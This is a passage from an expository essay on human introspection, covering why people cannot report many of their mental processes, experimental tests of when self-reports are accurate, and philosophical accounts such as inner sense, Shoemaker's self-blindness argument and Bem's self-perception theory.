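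People sometimes begin learning a skill with verbal instructions that they later stop needing. *Cause-effect perception in an object place task* describes the standard view that a learner begins by following instructions, and practice gradually turns them into an automatic routine that she barely notices. But adults don't usually teach children the rule for catching. They tell them to keep their eye on the ball, so the children never had a stated rule to forget. Adults can also learn a skill without being able to say much about it. When people learn to putt a golf ball while doing another task, they report few rules for how they do it.

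The psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John argued in 1994 that no one could report connection strengths, so a failure to report them doesn't show that people have unconscious knowledge. This is why Reed and colleagues also asked about the angle of gaze, which people can normally report because they can tell whether they are looking up or down. Fielders may instead use something else that changes along with the angle. But whatever they use is so closely related to the angle that, if they were aware of it, they should have been able to work out the right answer.

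*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that philosophers and scientists have been too quick to separate skill from knowing facts. A fielder does need to know some facts, such as that she should catch the ball before it bounces, but she can know these without knowing how her gaze guides her. People can also discover the unstated rules they follow by watching what they do. Linguists, for example, discover rules of grammar partly by asking themselves which sentences sound right, although they cannot introspect on how they reach those judgments.

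### Ten bits a second

Even if every mental process were open to introspection, nobody could keep up with them all. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour uses information at only about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist types ten characters a second, each carrying only about one bit because English is so predictable. The paper's estimates for different activities range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, including about 12 for a champion memorising a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded and 18 for one memorising a pack of cards.

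The senses take in far more information than a person can report. By one estimate, a single cone, a colour-detecting cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. A person reporting at 10 bits a second would need about five years to describe what one eye can take in during a single second, so most of it must go unreported.

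People also seem to pursue only one line of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although considering several at once would be a great advantage. If introspection competes for the same limited capacity, a grandmaster who tries to observe how she chooses a move will have less of it left for choosing the move.

The figure of ten bits a second does not measure consciousness, because it counts only what changes the outcome of a task (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). If a typist hits a key slightly harder than usual, this adds nothing to the figure, even if she notices it. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity of cognitive control, which selects what reaches the conscious mind, at about 3 to 4 bits a second. *The restless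 brain* cites estimates of 100 bits a second or less for visual awareness. All these rates are tiny compared with the rate at which information enters the eye.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that he was convinced by Zheng and Meister's argument about conscious tasks, but that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including those signals, he said, would give a much higher rate. Zheng and Meister do consider unconscious processing, but mainly whether it stores a lot of information in the brain. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, which limited the range of orientations the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40. Even a brain that adapted perfectly would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This doesn't answer Sauerbrei, because a body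 may use a great deal of information to stay upright without storing any of it.

His criticism strengthens the case that introspection is limited, since it means that even more goes on unreported. But limited capacity explains only how much people can report at once, not which things they can report. Whether the position of the stockings mattered and whether a fielder's gaze was rising or falling are questions with only two possible answers. Nine students who had been asked to attend only to their gaze had plenty of capacity to report it, yet most still did not describe it correctly.

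### Traces that fade

Some mental steps may be conscious but vanish before anyone can report them. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed twelve letters in three rows for a twentieth of a second. People could usually name only four or five. But when a tone immediately after the flash signaled which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. They must therefore have had about nine letters available for a moment. When Sperling delayed the tone by a second, the advantage almost disappeared.

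A passing thought may disappear while the thinker is still describing the one before it. If introspection works by detecting mental states, as many philosophers have supposed, it may always be slightly late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on this view a short time will pass between a mental state and the judgment about it.

But fading memory explains only why people lose something they could once have reported. The experiments on delay that followed Nisbett and Wilson's paper gave little support to the idea that people briefly know what influenced their judgments and then forget it. Reed and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 28% when students described an imagined catch to 44% when another group chose from a list, and to 53% when that group had just caught a ball. Neither increase was statistically significant, and the overall difference was borderline and came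 partly from giving people a list. Asking sooner may have helped a little, but many of the students were still wrong about something that had happened about a second earlier.

### No observer can record its whole self

A person who knew everything going on in her mind would also have to know about that knowledge, since it would be in her mind too. In 1899 the philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the ground in England. It would have to contain a map of itself, which would contain a smaller map, and so on without end. Any real map has limited detail, so it must leave something out.

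*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proved that an observer who is part of a system cannot distinguish all of that system's present states. This is true whether the system obeys classical or quantum physics, and whether it changes deterministically or partly by chance.

A row of ten switches, each either on or off, has 1,024 possible states. If three of the switches are the observer's record of the whole row, the record has only eight possible states, so each has to stand for 128 states of the row. Even if the record used nine switches, each of its states would stand for two states of the row. The record could avoid this only by taking up the whole row. An outsider with ten separate switches could copy the row exactly.

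Breuer's result rules out distinguishing all of a system's states from within, but it still allows a system to record some facts about itself. A record of three switches can correctly show whether three of the other switches are on. A shopper who wants to know why she chose a pair of stockings doesn't need to know the state of every cell in her brain. The theorem also allows a system to contain a complete description of its own rules. Programmers have written short programs that print their own entire text, although printing this text does not record everything happening in the computer as the program runs.

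Breuer's theorem implies that no observer whose mind is larger than its record of itself can know its own mind completely. It doesn't explain why people can report some mental processes and not others. The theorem applies equally to long division and face recognition, but people can report many of the steps in long division and hardly any of those involved in recognising a face.

### Why wrong theories survive

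Over the years, a fielder learns to run the right way because she drops the ball when she runs the wrong way, but this doesn't teach her to describe what she is doing. If she mistakenly believes that she watches for the highest point of the flight, she will still catch the ball, because her belief doesn't guide her running. She may even take the catch as evidence that she is right.

Experience may make people more confident in a wrong theory. Among the nine students, those more skilled at ball games were more confident about how their gaze would move, but no more accurate. Only two of the nine were in the most skilled category, so this is weak evidence. Still, we would expect this result if practice gives people feedback on their catching but not on their explanations of it.

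Reed and colleagues suggest that it is useful for the skill of catching a ball to be hidden from the fielder. A fielder who ran so that her gaze rose and then fell, as many people think it should, would never catch anything, so it helps that this theory can't affect how she runs. But she holds the theory only because she can't observe how she catches, so the danger of acting on it doesn't explain why the skill is hidden in the first place.

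The lack-of-feedback account of opacity has the same weakness. It explains why people may stay wrong for decades about a process they can't observe, but not why they can't observe it. The mistake should often be easy to correct. A fielder who watched a film of her own catch, with her angle of gaze marked on every frame, would probably change her mind in a minute. But she would have learned the rule from the film rather than by introspection.

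### Motives for not knowing

Freud thought people keep some things out of consciousness because facing them would be painful. In 1976, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested instead that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. A man selling a car with a bad gearbox may sound more honest if he has convinced himself that the noise it makes is harmless.

von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that self-deception evolved because it has several advantages of this kind. The seller will not show signs of lying, because he isn't knowingly lying. He also doesn't have the mental effort of keeping two stories straight. If the buyer finds out, she may be less angry with a man who made an honest mistake. Apart from particular lies, people who think too highly of themselves may come across as more confident and do better socially.

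To explain how one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived, von Hippel and Trivers propose that different mental processes can hold different information. The seller might unconsciously remember what the mechanic told him while consciously remembering only that the car passed its last test.

The theory that self-deception makes people better at deceiving others had little direct evidence when it was published. Most of the research cited for it was about how people mislead themselves. Other evidence suggests that ordinary liars may not need to deceive themselves to be believed. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in 2006 and found that people distinguish lies from truths only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Defenders of the theory can reply that a buyer who knows the seller and can question him will do better than a stranger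 watching a video. Even so, self-deception carries a risk, because a seller who believes his own false story about a car's gearbox may rely on the car himself.

Many cases also have a simpler explanation. The philosopher Alfred Mele argued in 1997 that people can deceive themselves without intending to and without knowing the truth at some deeper level. A father who wants to believe that his son is doing well at school may read the good parts of a report carefully and skim the rest. His wish affects his belief by affecting how he reads the evidence, and no part of his mind has to hide the truth from him.

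Motives probably account for some of what people don't know about themselves, especially about their faults. But they explain little about the cases that best show that some mental processes are hidden from introspection. A fielder gains nothing by being wrong about her angle of gaze, and a shopper has no obvious reason to hide from herself that she prefers things on the right.

### What could help

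The table lists what would help a person learn about a process under each explanation. Outside measurement can nearly always help, but it gives people the kind of knowledge a well-informed stranger could have. Most entries are inferred from how each explanation is supposed to work, since researchers have tested few of them directly.

| Why the process is hidden | Attention | Training | Quicker questioning | Outside measurement |
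|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems pass on only their results | No, if the steps never leave the system | Sometimes, as with the art student | No | Yes |
| The knowledge lies in skills or connection strengths | Little; most students who attended to their gaze still described it wrongly | It can teach the rule as a fact | Little | Yes, for example by filming a catch |
| Conscious capacity is small | Yes, for a few things at a time | Little; even memory champions take in few bits a second | No | Yes |
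| Traces fade | Yes, if the person attends at the time | Perhaps, by practising immediate reports | Yes | Yes, if someone records the process as it happens |
| An observer cannot record its whole self | Only for parts of the mind | Only for parts of the mind | No | Yes, in principle |
| Feedback does not correct wrong theories | Little; a theory can override recent experience | Yes, if it tests the person's explanation | Little | Yes |
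| The person has a motive not to know | Perhaps, if the person is willing to look | Perhaps | Little | Partly; behaviour is easier to measure than motives |

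## Which reports about one's own mind are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies could not show how often people are right. Measuring that requires a broader sample of questions and a test that gives people a fair chance to show what they know.

### What a fair test needs

A researcher needs an independent measure of the mental process, or there is nothing to check the report against. The researcher also needs a good way of finding out what the person knows. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, give four criteria for this:

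1. Reliability: the answer should not depend on things that have no effect on the behaviour itself, such as a wish to please the experimenter.
2. Relevance: the question should be about the information the person used.
3. Immediacy: the researcher should ask during the behaviour, if asking doesn't change it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
4. Sensitivity: the person should have the best possible conditions for remembering, such as seeing the same material again.

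Relevance is the hardest to judge. Suppose a man orders spinach because he thinks it is healthy, and he thinks so because, when he was a child, his mother told him it contains iron. If he says he ordered it for his health and doesn't mention his mother, he has still correctly reported what he had in mind when he ordered.

Newell and Shanks think the question about the position of the stockings fails this criterion. A shopper may look at the pairs from left to right and prefer each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. The pairs are identical, so she ends up with the one on the far right, and she would be correct to say that she judged by quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice. Shoppers usually looked from left to right, but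 the researchers never asked them whether they had used such a rule. Even a shopper who used it would not know that she would have chosen a different pair if she had started at the other end.

The other criteria help explain why experts have often seemed ignorant of how they make judgments. In a 1972 study, 13 stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to different facts about a company. Their answers correlated at only .34 with the weights that best explained their decisions. But they gave these answers once, after making all the decisions. David Lagnado and colleagues asked people learning a prediction task to rate, after every prediction, how much they had relied on each clue. These ratings agreed well with the weights they had actually used.

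Another study tested whether family doctors could recognise how they made decisions. The doctors had decided whether to prescribe a drug for 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts such as age and cholesterol level. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts, each showing how much one doctor's decisions had depended on each fact, and chose the three that seemed most like their own. The doctor's own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But a doctor who has always thought cholesterol more important than age could recognise her chart from that belief, without having observed herself making any of the decisions.

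Measures of awareness can also be too inconsistent to trust. *Progressing, not regressing* found that only four of 18 experiments on unconscious processing used a measure of awareness that met a common standard of consistency. If a measure is inconsistent, some people who were aware of a stimulus will score as unaware by chance, and researchers will mistake their performance for unconscious processing.

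Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the criticism of the measures but think this conclusion understates the evidence. In a reply to their critics, Shanks and Newell reject the view that all decision making should count as unconscious until someone proves otherwise. But even if people can report what influenced them, they may know it without introspection. A fair test therefore also needs to compare their reports with those of outsiders who have seen the same choices.

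### A hundred choices between homes

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Afterwards, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute and what method they had used to choose.

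One method is to add up everything good and bad about each home:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each *x* is the home's score on one attribute, and each *w* is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20, and ignores the rest. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.695. Home B scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.555. She chooses A because its value is higher.

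People often use a simpler method. They may decide by a single attribute, weight everything they care about equally, or consider only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. If the woman weighted size and kitchen equally, she would choose B, so researchers can infer her method as well as her tastes from her choices. There are six possible methods, counting the full calculation, these shortcuts and their combinations. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate which method and weights best explained each person's choices. When they tested the model on simulated people, it usually identified the correct method and recovered the weights almost perfectly. Only about 40% of the real participants used the full calculation, although earlier studies had assumed that everyone did.

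| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| People who reported the correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have given the correct method one time in six. People knew a lot about which factors mattered to them, but more than half were wrong about how they had combined those factors.

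In two further studies, 421 observers each watched the choices of one person from the first homes study or the film study and tried to work out that person's weights and method. Morris and colleagues paid the observers, but not the people who had made the choices, extra for accurate answers. Even so, the observers' average correlation was lower than the choosers', at about .63 for homes and .32 for films, and they were less likely to identify the correct method.

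The people who made the choices may have had other knowledge that the observers lacked. For example, a woman who lives in Manhattan may already know that she will put up with a small flat to be near the centre. Two findings make this explanation less likely. Observers of similar age, race and background to the person they watched were no more accurate than other observers, and people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their own choices. However, a stranger of the same age and race may know little about someone's tastes. A sister would be a better observer, and in the earlier study of how families ranked colleges, people described their own rankings more accurately than their relatives could.

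The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results of the studies about homes. Their average prediction for the weights was a correlation of .44, and none predicted more than .80. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at .32. But the average prediction for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right. The experts seem to have underestimated how well people know what matters to them in a choice like this, without being too pessimistic about self-knowledge in general.

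### Why the shoppers did worse

The task made accurate reports easier. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to remember. The table listed every attribute that the researchers later asked about, whereas people choosing a job or a friend rarely have a table of nine attributes to look at. The researchers also told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, though people did not know that they would have to explain their choices.

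Nisbett and Wilson had asked about influences that people would not normally treat as reasons, such as the position of a garment, whereas Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people could deliberately weigh. Someone could know exactly how much she cared about the kitchen without knowing that she tended to choose the home on the right. Morris and colleagues did not test this, and they excluded anyone who chose the same side on more than 80% of trials, presumably because such people were not trying. They suggest that a future study could change people's choices with subtle visual cues and test whether people can report the change. If the people choosing could do this better than observers, it would be much stronger evidence that they had observed their own decisions.

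Nisbett and Bellows had compared group averages, whereas Morris and colleagues compared each person's report with that person's own choices. Each participant also saw the attributes vary a hundred times, whereas a shopper saw only one arrangement of stockings. The observers could learn from the hundred choices too, which may explain why even they did fairly well, but not why they were less accurate.

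The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People can often report how much they cared about something they consciously considered, even if they can't report what else affected their decision.

### Thinking aloud

The studies of homes and films relied on memory. Ericsson and Simon, who had criticised Nisbett and Wilson for asking their questions too late, thought that people should say what is on their minds while they work. In *Protocol Analysis* (1984), they distinguish three kinds of speech. A person may say aloud words already in her head, put a nonverbal thought, such as an image, into words, or explain what she is doing. They expect that the first two may slow her down but will not change the order of her thoughts. They expect explaining to change it, because she has to think about something extra.

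Someone multiplying 36 by 24 might say "144", then "720", then "864". A listener can work out that she multiplied 36 by 4 and by 20, then added the results. If she makes a mistake, the listener can often see where. The listener can therefore partly check her words against her answer and the time she takes. She probably doesn't know how she remembered that 6 times 4 is 24, but she doesn't need to know that to report each intermediate result.

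In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. The studies had nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than those who worked silently, which suggests that explaining changed how they worked.

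This answers the worry that asking people to talk will disrupt the thinking they are reporting. It doesn't show that they report everything, since a person could solve a problem equally well and leave out half of what she thought. Thinking aloud also reveals more about the steps in a person's thinking than about what influenced it. In MacCoun's small experiment, it did not make people noticeably better at saying what had affected their judgments of others. The method works best for tasks like arithmetic or chess, where a person reaches a series of intermediate results and can name each one.

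### Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

Psychologists have often described implicit attitudes as unconscious. These are automatic reactions that researchers try to measure without asking people about them, most often with the Implicit Association Test. In one version, a person sorts pictures and words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, one key is for pictures of women and words about language, and the other is for pictures of men and words about mathematics. Another round swaps the pairings. If the person is faster with the first pairings, the test records an association between women and language.

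In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results before they took five such tests. Three of the tests compared reactions to Black, Asian and Latin American people with reactions to white people. The other two compared reactions to celebrities and ordinary people, and to children and adults (Goedderz, 2023). In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024) combined 17 replications and found that people could predict the pattern of their own scores. The average correlation, after correction, was .56, with .61 in laboratory studies and .37 online. In *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes*, Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues (2023) report that people also made accurate predictions on two other tests.

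People might predict their own scores by guessing what most people would score. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, tested this with 86 people and five tests of gender stereotypes. The average correlation between predictions and scores was .63, and a person's own predictions were more accurate than those of a randomly chosen participant. But this is a weaker observer comparison than the one with homes and films, because the other participant had never seen the person do anything.

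The philosopher Jules Holroyd holds that people only infer their implicit attitudes from their behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* suggests in reply that people could not have observed their behaviour on a test they had not yet taken. This reply is weak, because they could have observed similar behaviour before. A man who has noticed that he relaxes when a child joins the conversation can guess without introspecting how he will score on a test about children. He could also guess from his openly held opinions.

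To remove such clues, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, tested attitudes formed in the laboratory. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports eight experiments of this kind, with 6,794 people. The researchers pushed people's implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite directions, so that anyone who relied on their stated opinion would mispredict their implicit test score. On average, people's predictions followed their explicit attitudes. Individual predictions were related to implicit scores when a person's two attitudes agreed (.35), but hardly at all when they differed (.06).

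This is strong evidence, though not quite conclusive, that many of the accurate predictions came from inference. The implicit attitudes created in the laboratory were fairly weak, and people may be able to feel a strong reaction but not a weak one. Researchers also disagree about what the Implicit Association Test measures, as *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* describes, so predicting a score quite accurately does not prove that someone has observed an attitude. Both sides can accept that a low correlation between explicit opinions and test scores does not mean people are unable to predict their scores.

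### Knowing when one is right

People can also report how likely their answer to a question is to be correct. This is a form of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Researchers can check these reports more easily than most introspective reports because they can compare a person's confidence with whether the answer was right.

Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 1,000 times whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right, and say each time whether they are sure. They have the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2, and neither favours left or right. Each gets about 841 answers right and 159 wrong.

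| | "Sure" when right | "Sure" when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 500 of 841 (59%) | 23 of 159 (14%) |
| Ben | 500 of 841 (59%) | 57 of 159 (36%) |

Anna's confidence is a better guide to whether she is right. But comparing these percentages is not always fair. Carla has a d′ of only 1, so she gets about 69% of her answers right. Even if she uses everything she sees to rate her confidence, her mistakes will be harder to recognise, so she might be sure of 59% of her right answers and 36% of her wrong ones, exactly like Ben.

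Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a solution in 2012, called meta-d′. It is the d′ that a person would need in order to produce the same confidence ratings, if they made full use of their evidence. Anna's meta-d′ is 2, the same as her d′. Ben's is 1, because Carla could produce his pattern of confidence with a d′ of 1. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ shows how efficiently each person judges their own answers:

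Anna: 2/2 = 1.0  Ben: 1/2 = 0.5  Carla: 1/1 = 1.0

Carla therefore judges her own answers as well as Anna judges hers, although Carla is worse at the task. The measure also separates this ability from a habit of saying "sure", much as d′ separates sensitivity from a habit of saying "yes".

In 2010, Stephen Fleming and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of a visual task so that everyone answered correctly about 71% of the time. People still differed considerably in how well their confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Morris and colleagues cite studies in which people's confidence in a choice often tracked how good the choice was.

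Confidence may still come partly from clues available to an outsider. If Anna notices that she took a long time to answer, she can infer that the question was hard, and so could someone with a stopwatch. A high meta-d′ therefore shows that people know something useful about their answers, but not that they learned it by introspection. Anna's confidence can also be a good guide to whether she is right even if she doesn't know how her visual system detects motion.

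### Are reports of experience any safer?

Nisbett and Wilson thought people were much better at reporting mental contents than mental processes. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people report even the contents reliably. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he argues that people make serious mistakes about their own current experience, even when they reflect on it patiently.

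One of his examples is peripheral vision. Many people think they see a large part of the scene clearly, with some blurring at the edges. A person can test this by staring straight ahead, holding a playing card she hasn't looked at out to one side at arm's length, and slowly moving it towards the centre. She will probably have to bring it surprisingly close to the centre before she can identify it. Many people then say they see clearly only in a small area, which moves around with their eyes.

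The example can be put as an argument:

1. Before the test, a person says that a large area of her visual experience is clear at any one moment.
2. Afterwards, she says that only a small area is.
3. Her visual experience did not change in this respect between the two reports.
4. So at least one of the reports is wrong.

This requires no independent measure of her experience, which nobody has, but it does require her to mean the same thing by "clear" both times. At first she may have meant that she can clearly see whatever she looks at, which is true. She could also reject the third premise, because staring straight ahead while attending to something off to one side is an unusual way of seeing. Schwitzgebel can reply that he asked about her experience at one moment, not about what she would see if she moved her eyes. People seem to find this question hard, which is a problem for the idea that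 they can answer it just by looking inward.

Visual imagery is similar. Schwitzgebel asks readers to imagine the front of their house, then asks whether they can picture all of it at once, how much of it is detailed, and whether every part had a colour before they thought about its colour. Many people become less sure of their answers. He also points out that people who report vivid imagery do not reliably do better on tests that seem to need it, such as imagining an object rotating. But people could solve these tests without imagery, so the tests may not measure it well.

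In 2011, Joel Pearson and colleagues described a test of whether people can accurately rate how vivid their mental images are. They asked people to imagine a striped pattern, then showed a different pattern to each eye. People usually see only one pattern of such a pair at a time, and imagining one beforehand makes it more likely to appear first. This effect was stronger on trials when people had rated their image as more vivid. Their ratings of individual images were therefore at least partly accurate, though they could still have been wrong about how much detail the images contained.

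The psychologist Russell Hurlburt thinks people can describe their experience accurately if they describe one moment at a time. In his method, a person carries a device that beeps at random times. She notes what was in her experience just before the beep, and within a day an interviewer helps her describe it. The interviewer tries not to assume that the experience included words, images or feelings. In *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel interview a young woman they call Melanie in this way and argue about whether to believe her.

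Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel agree that people's general claims about their experience are often wrong. People may say they always think in words, for example, but when Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey sampled the experience of 30 students, they found inner speech in only about 26% of the samples. Hurlburt therefore trusts careful reports of particular moments more than general claims. Schwitzgebel is more willing to believe Melanie, their interview subject, about the topic of a thought than about details such as whether it came in words. She may fill these in from memory or from her ideas about what minds are like, and careful questioning may encourage her to say more than she knows.

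Neither Hurlburt nor Schwitzgebel could check Melanie's experience directly. Similar reports from the same person in different interviews are some evidence that the interviewer isn't suggesting the answers, but the person could be making the same mistake every time. Hurlburt's strongest point may be that people are sometimes surprised by what they report, so they can't simply be repeating what they already believed. But their surprise doesn't show that the new report is accurate.

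Even ordinary emotions can be hard to report accurately. Schwitzgebel describes washing the dishes when his wife says he seems angry about it. He sincerely denies it, but thinks she may be right, because she can read his face better than he can read his own mind. People are probably far more reliable when they report a sharp pain or say they are thinking about lunch. The distinction between contents and processes therefore cannot tell us which reports to trust. Someone may know an intermediate step in a calculation better than she knows how much of her visual field is clear, although the step is part of a process and her visual experience is a content.

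### When a report is likely to be right

A woman who compared several flats on rent, size and distance from work before renting one can probably say fairly accurately how much each of these mattered. She is less likely to know whether the sunshine on the day she saw the flat also influenced her. It may have put her in a good mood without her ever considering it.

Decisions that require people to combine information may be easier to report than simple reactions. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* tested how much images that people could not consciously see affected their decisions. People were right 58% of the time when the decision depended only on the hidden image, and 54% when they had to combine it with something visible. When the task also required logical inference, they did not reliably do better than chance. Perhaps people usually need to be conscious of information to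 reason with it flexibly, which would also make it easier to report. But the experiment tested images that people could not consciously see, not influences such as sunshine, which people can see without recognising that it affects them.

The wording and timing of the question matter too. Like the students in the guided interviews, the woman will probably remember more if someone asks what she was thinking just before she signed than if they ask why she chose the flat. She will probably also do better with a list of things that might have mattered, as long as it doesn't suggest which answer the researcher wants, because recognising something is easier than recalling it. She can describe one decision more reliably than how she usually makes decisions.

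Reports are less trustworthy when they involve an unspoken comparison with other people. Goedderz distinguishes knowing one's automatic reactions from knowing how to label them. A man may correctly predict that he will react more warmly to white people than to Black people, and still be wrong to call his bias slight. He can't learn by introspection what counts as slight, because that depends partly on how other people react. He may also avoid a harsher word because it is embarrassing.

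People who feel they know themselves well are not necessarily more accurate. In the studies of homes and films, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave people questionnaires about their self-reflection and insight, as well as tests of attention and reasoning, but found nothing that reliably predicted who would be accurate. Some of the variation may have been measurement error, since each person's correlation was based on only nine attributes. Still, if the woman who rented the flat says she is introspective, that is little reason to believe her explanation.

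## Three accounts of how people know their own minds

The woman who rented the flat could probably say how much its size had mattered to her, but not whether the sunshine had. Any account of self-knowledge needs to explain both. The three main accounts of how people know their own mental states are that they detect them with an inner sense, that they interpret themselves much as they interpret other people, and that they find out what they think by considering the outside world.

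To compare these accounts, suppose that Ruth has a headache, believes that it will rain this afternoon, and has just picked the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings. She also interviews job applicants and gives lower marks to those with a foreign accent. She sincerely thinks that accents are irrelevant, and would be ashamed to learn that she marks these applicants down.

### Inner sense

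John Locke wrote in 1690 that people perceive the operations of their own minds through something so like a sense that it could be called "internal Sense". In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain". On his view, Ruth's headache normally causes her awareness of it, but the two are separate states, so she could in principle have either without the other.

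Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed in 2003 a simple way for such a scanner to work. They picture the mind as having a "belief box" and a "desire box", each containing representations:

1. Ruth's belief box contains "it will rain".
2. A monitoring mechanism copies this representation.
3. The mechanism adds "I believe that" to the front.
4. It puts the result, "I believe that it will rain", back in the belief box.

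Ruth now believes that she believes it will rain. Nichols and Stich suggest that a more complicated mechanism does something similar for perception, but they leave out the details.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alvin Goldman objects that a simple mechanism could not distinguish a belief from a desire. Ruth's state is a belief partly because of what it would lead her to do, such as take an umbrella, and the mechanism can't detect that by copying the words "it will rain". Nichols and Stich could reply that everything in the belief box is a belief, so the mechanism only has to register which box it is copying from. But the boxes are a metaphor for those same causes and effects, so this reply assumes part of what it should explain. It also leaves unclear how Ruth knows whether she is certain of rain or only fairly sure.

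The account works well for the headache and the belief about rain, but less well for the stockings. Ruth could learn through the mechanism that she thinks the right-hand pair is the best, but neither box contains a representation of how its position affected her, so there is nothing to copy. The same may be true of her bias, if it is only a habit of responding. If instead she unconsciously believes that people with foreign accents are less able, the mechanism should copy that belief too, and she should know about it. A defender of inner sense has to explain why it misses this belief but detects the one about rain.

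Nichols and Stich also argue that monitoring oneself and theorising about minds are separate abilities, because one can be impaired without the other. Autistic people often do badly on tests of what someone else believes, but some describe their own mental states in autobiographies. Nichols and Stich argue that people with schizophrenia can theorise about minds but may fail to recognise their own actions or thoughts as theirs. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, disputes both cases. He later pointed to studies in which people with schizophrenia also had difficulty working out what others were thinking, which would mean that schizophrenia does not leave theorising about minds intact.

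### Could a rational person be blind to her own mind?

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker thought the inner-sense account was wrong in principle. He imagined a "self-blind" man, George, who is as rational as anyone else and understands what beliefs are, but can learn about his own beliefs only in the ways other people can.

1. If people know their beliefs by an inner sense, a rational person could lack that sense, as some people lack sight. So George should be possible.
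2. Suppose George can see that it is raining. He is intelligent enough to realise that it would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."
3. So when someone asks him whether he believes that it is raining, he will say yes whenever he would say that it is raining.
4. He will therefore talk and act just like someone who knows what he believes, and there is no good reason to deny that he does know.
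5. So a rational person could not be self-blind, and people do not know their beliefs by an inner sense.

Shoemaker made a similar argument about pain. A rational man who takes an aspirin because he wants his headache to stop must realise that he has a headache. Shoemaker thought the brain state underlying a pain may be part of the brain state underlying the belief that one is in pain, in which case no separate scanner would be needed.

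The argument makes it implausible that people need an inner sense to know what they believe, but it does not show that they have none. George answers questions about his beliefs by considering the weather. He may lack an inner sense and still know his beliefs this way, but that would not show that other people lack one, just as a blind man's learning the shape of a cup by touch does not show that other people can't see it. The argument also helps little with Ruth's bias, because she is already blind to it and is perfectly rational in most other respects.

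### Reading oneself as one reads others

Gilbert Ryle thought that people know themselves much as a constant companion could. He accepted that Ruth doesn't need to watch her own behaviour to know that she is thinking about the weather, because she can notice what she is silently saying to herself, which he called "silent soliloquy". He thought she learns about her own thoughts from this in much the same way as she learns about a friend's thoughts from what the friend says.

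In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and its circumstances, at least when they have few clear feelings to go on. He was reinterpreting a 1959 experiment in which students spent an hour on dull tasks and were then paid to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid one dollar later said they had enjoyed the tasks more than students paid twenty dollars did. Bem played outsiders a recording that described one of these students, and their guesses about how much the student had enjoyed the tasks followed the same pattern. Twenty dollars may be enough to explain why someone would praise a dull task, but one dollar is so little that the person probably liked it. The students could have drawn the same conclusion about themselves.

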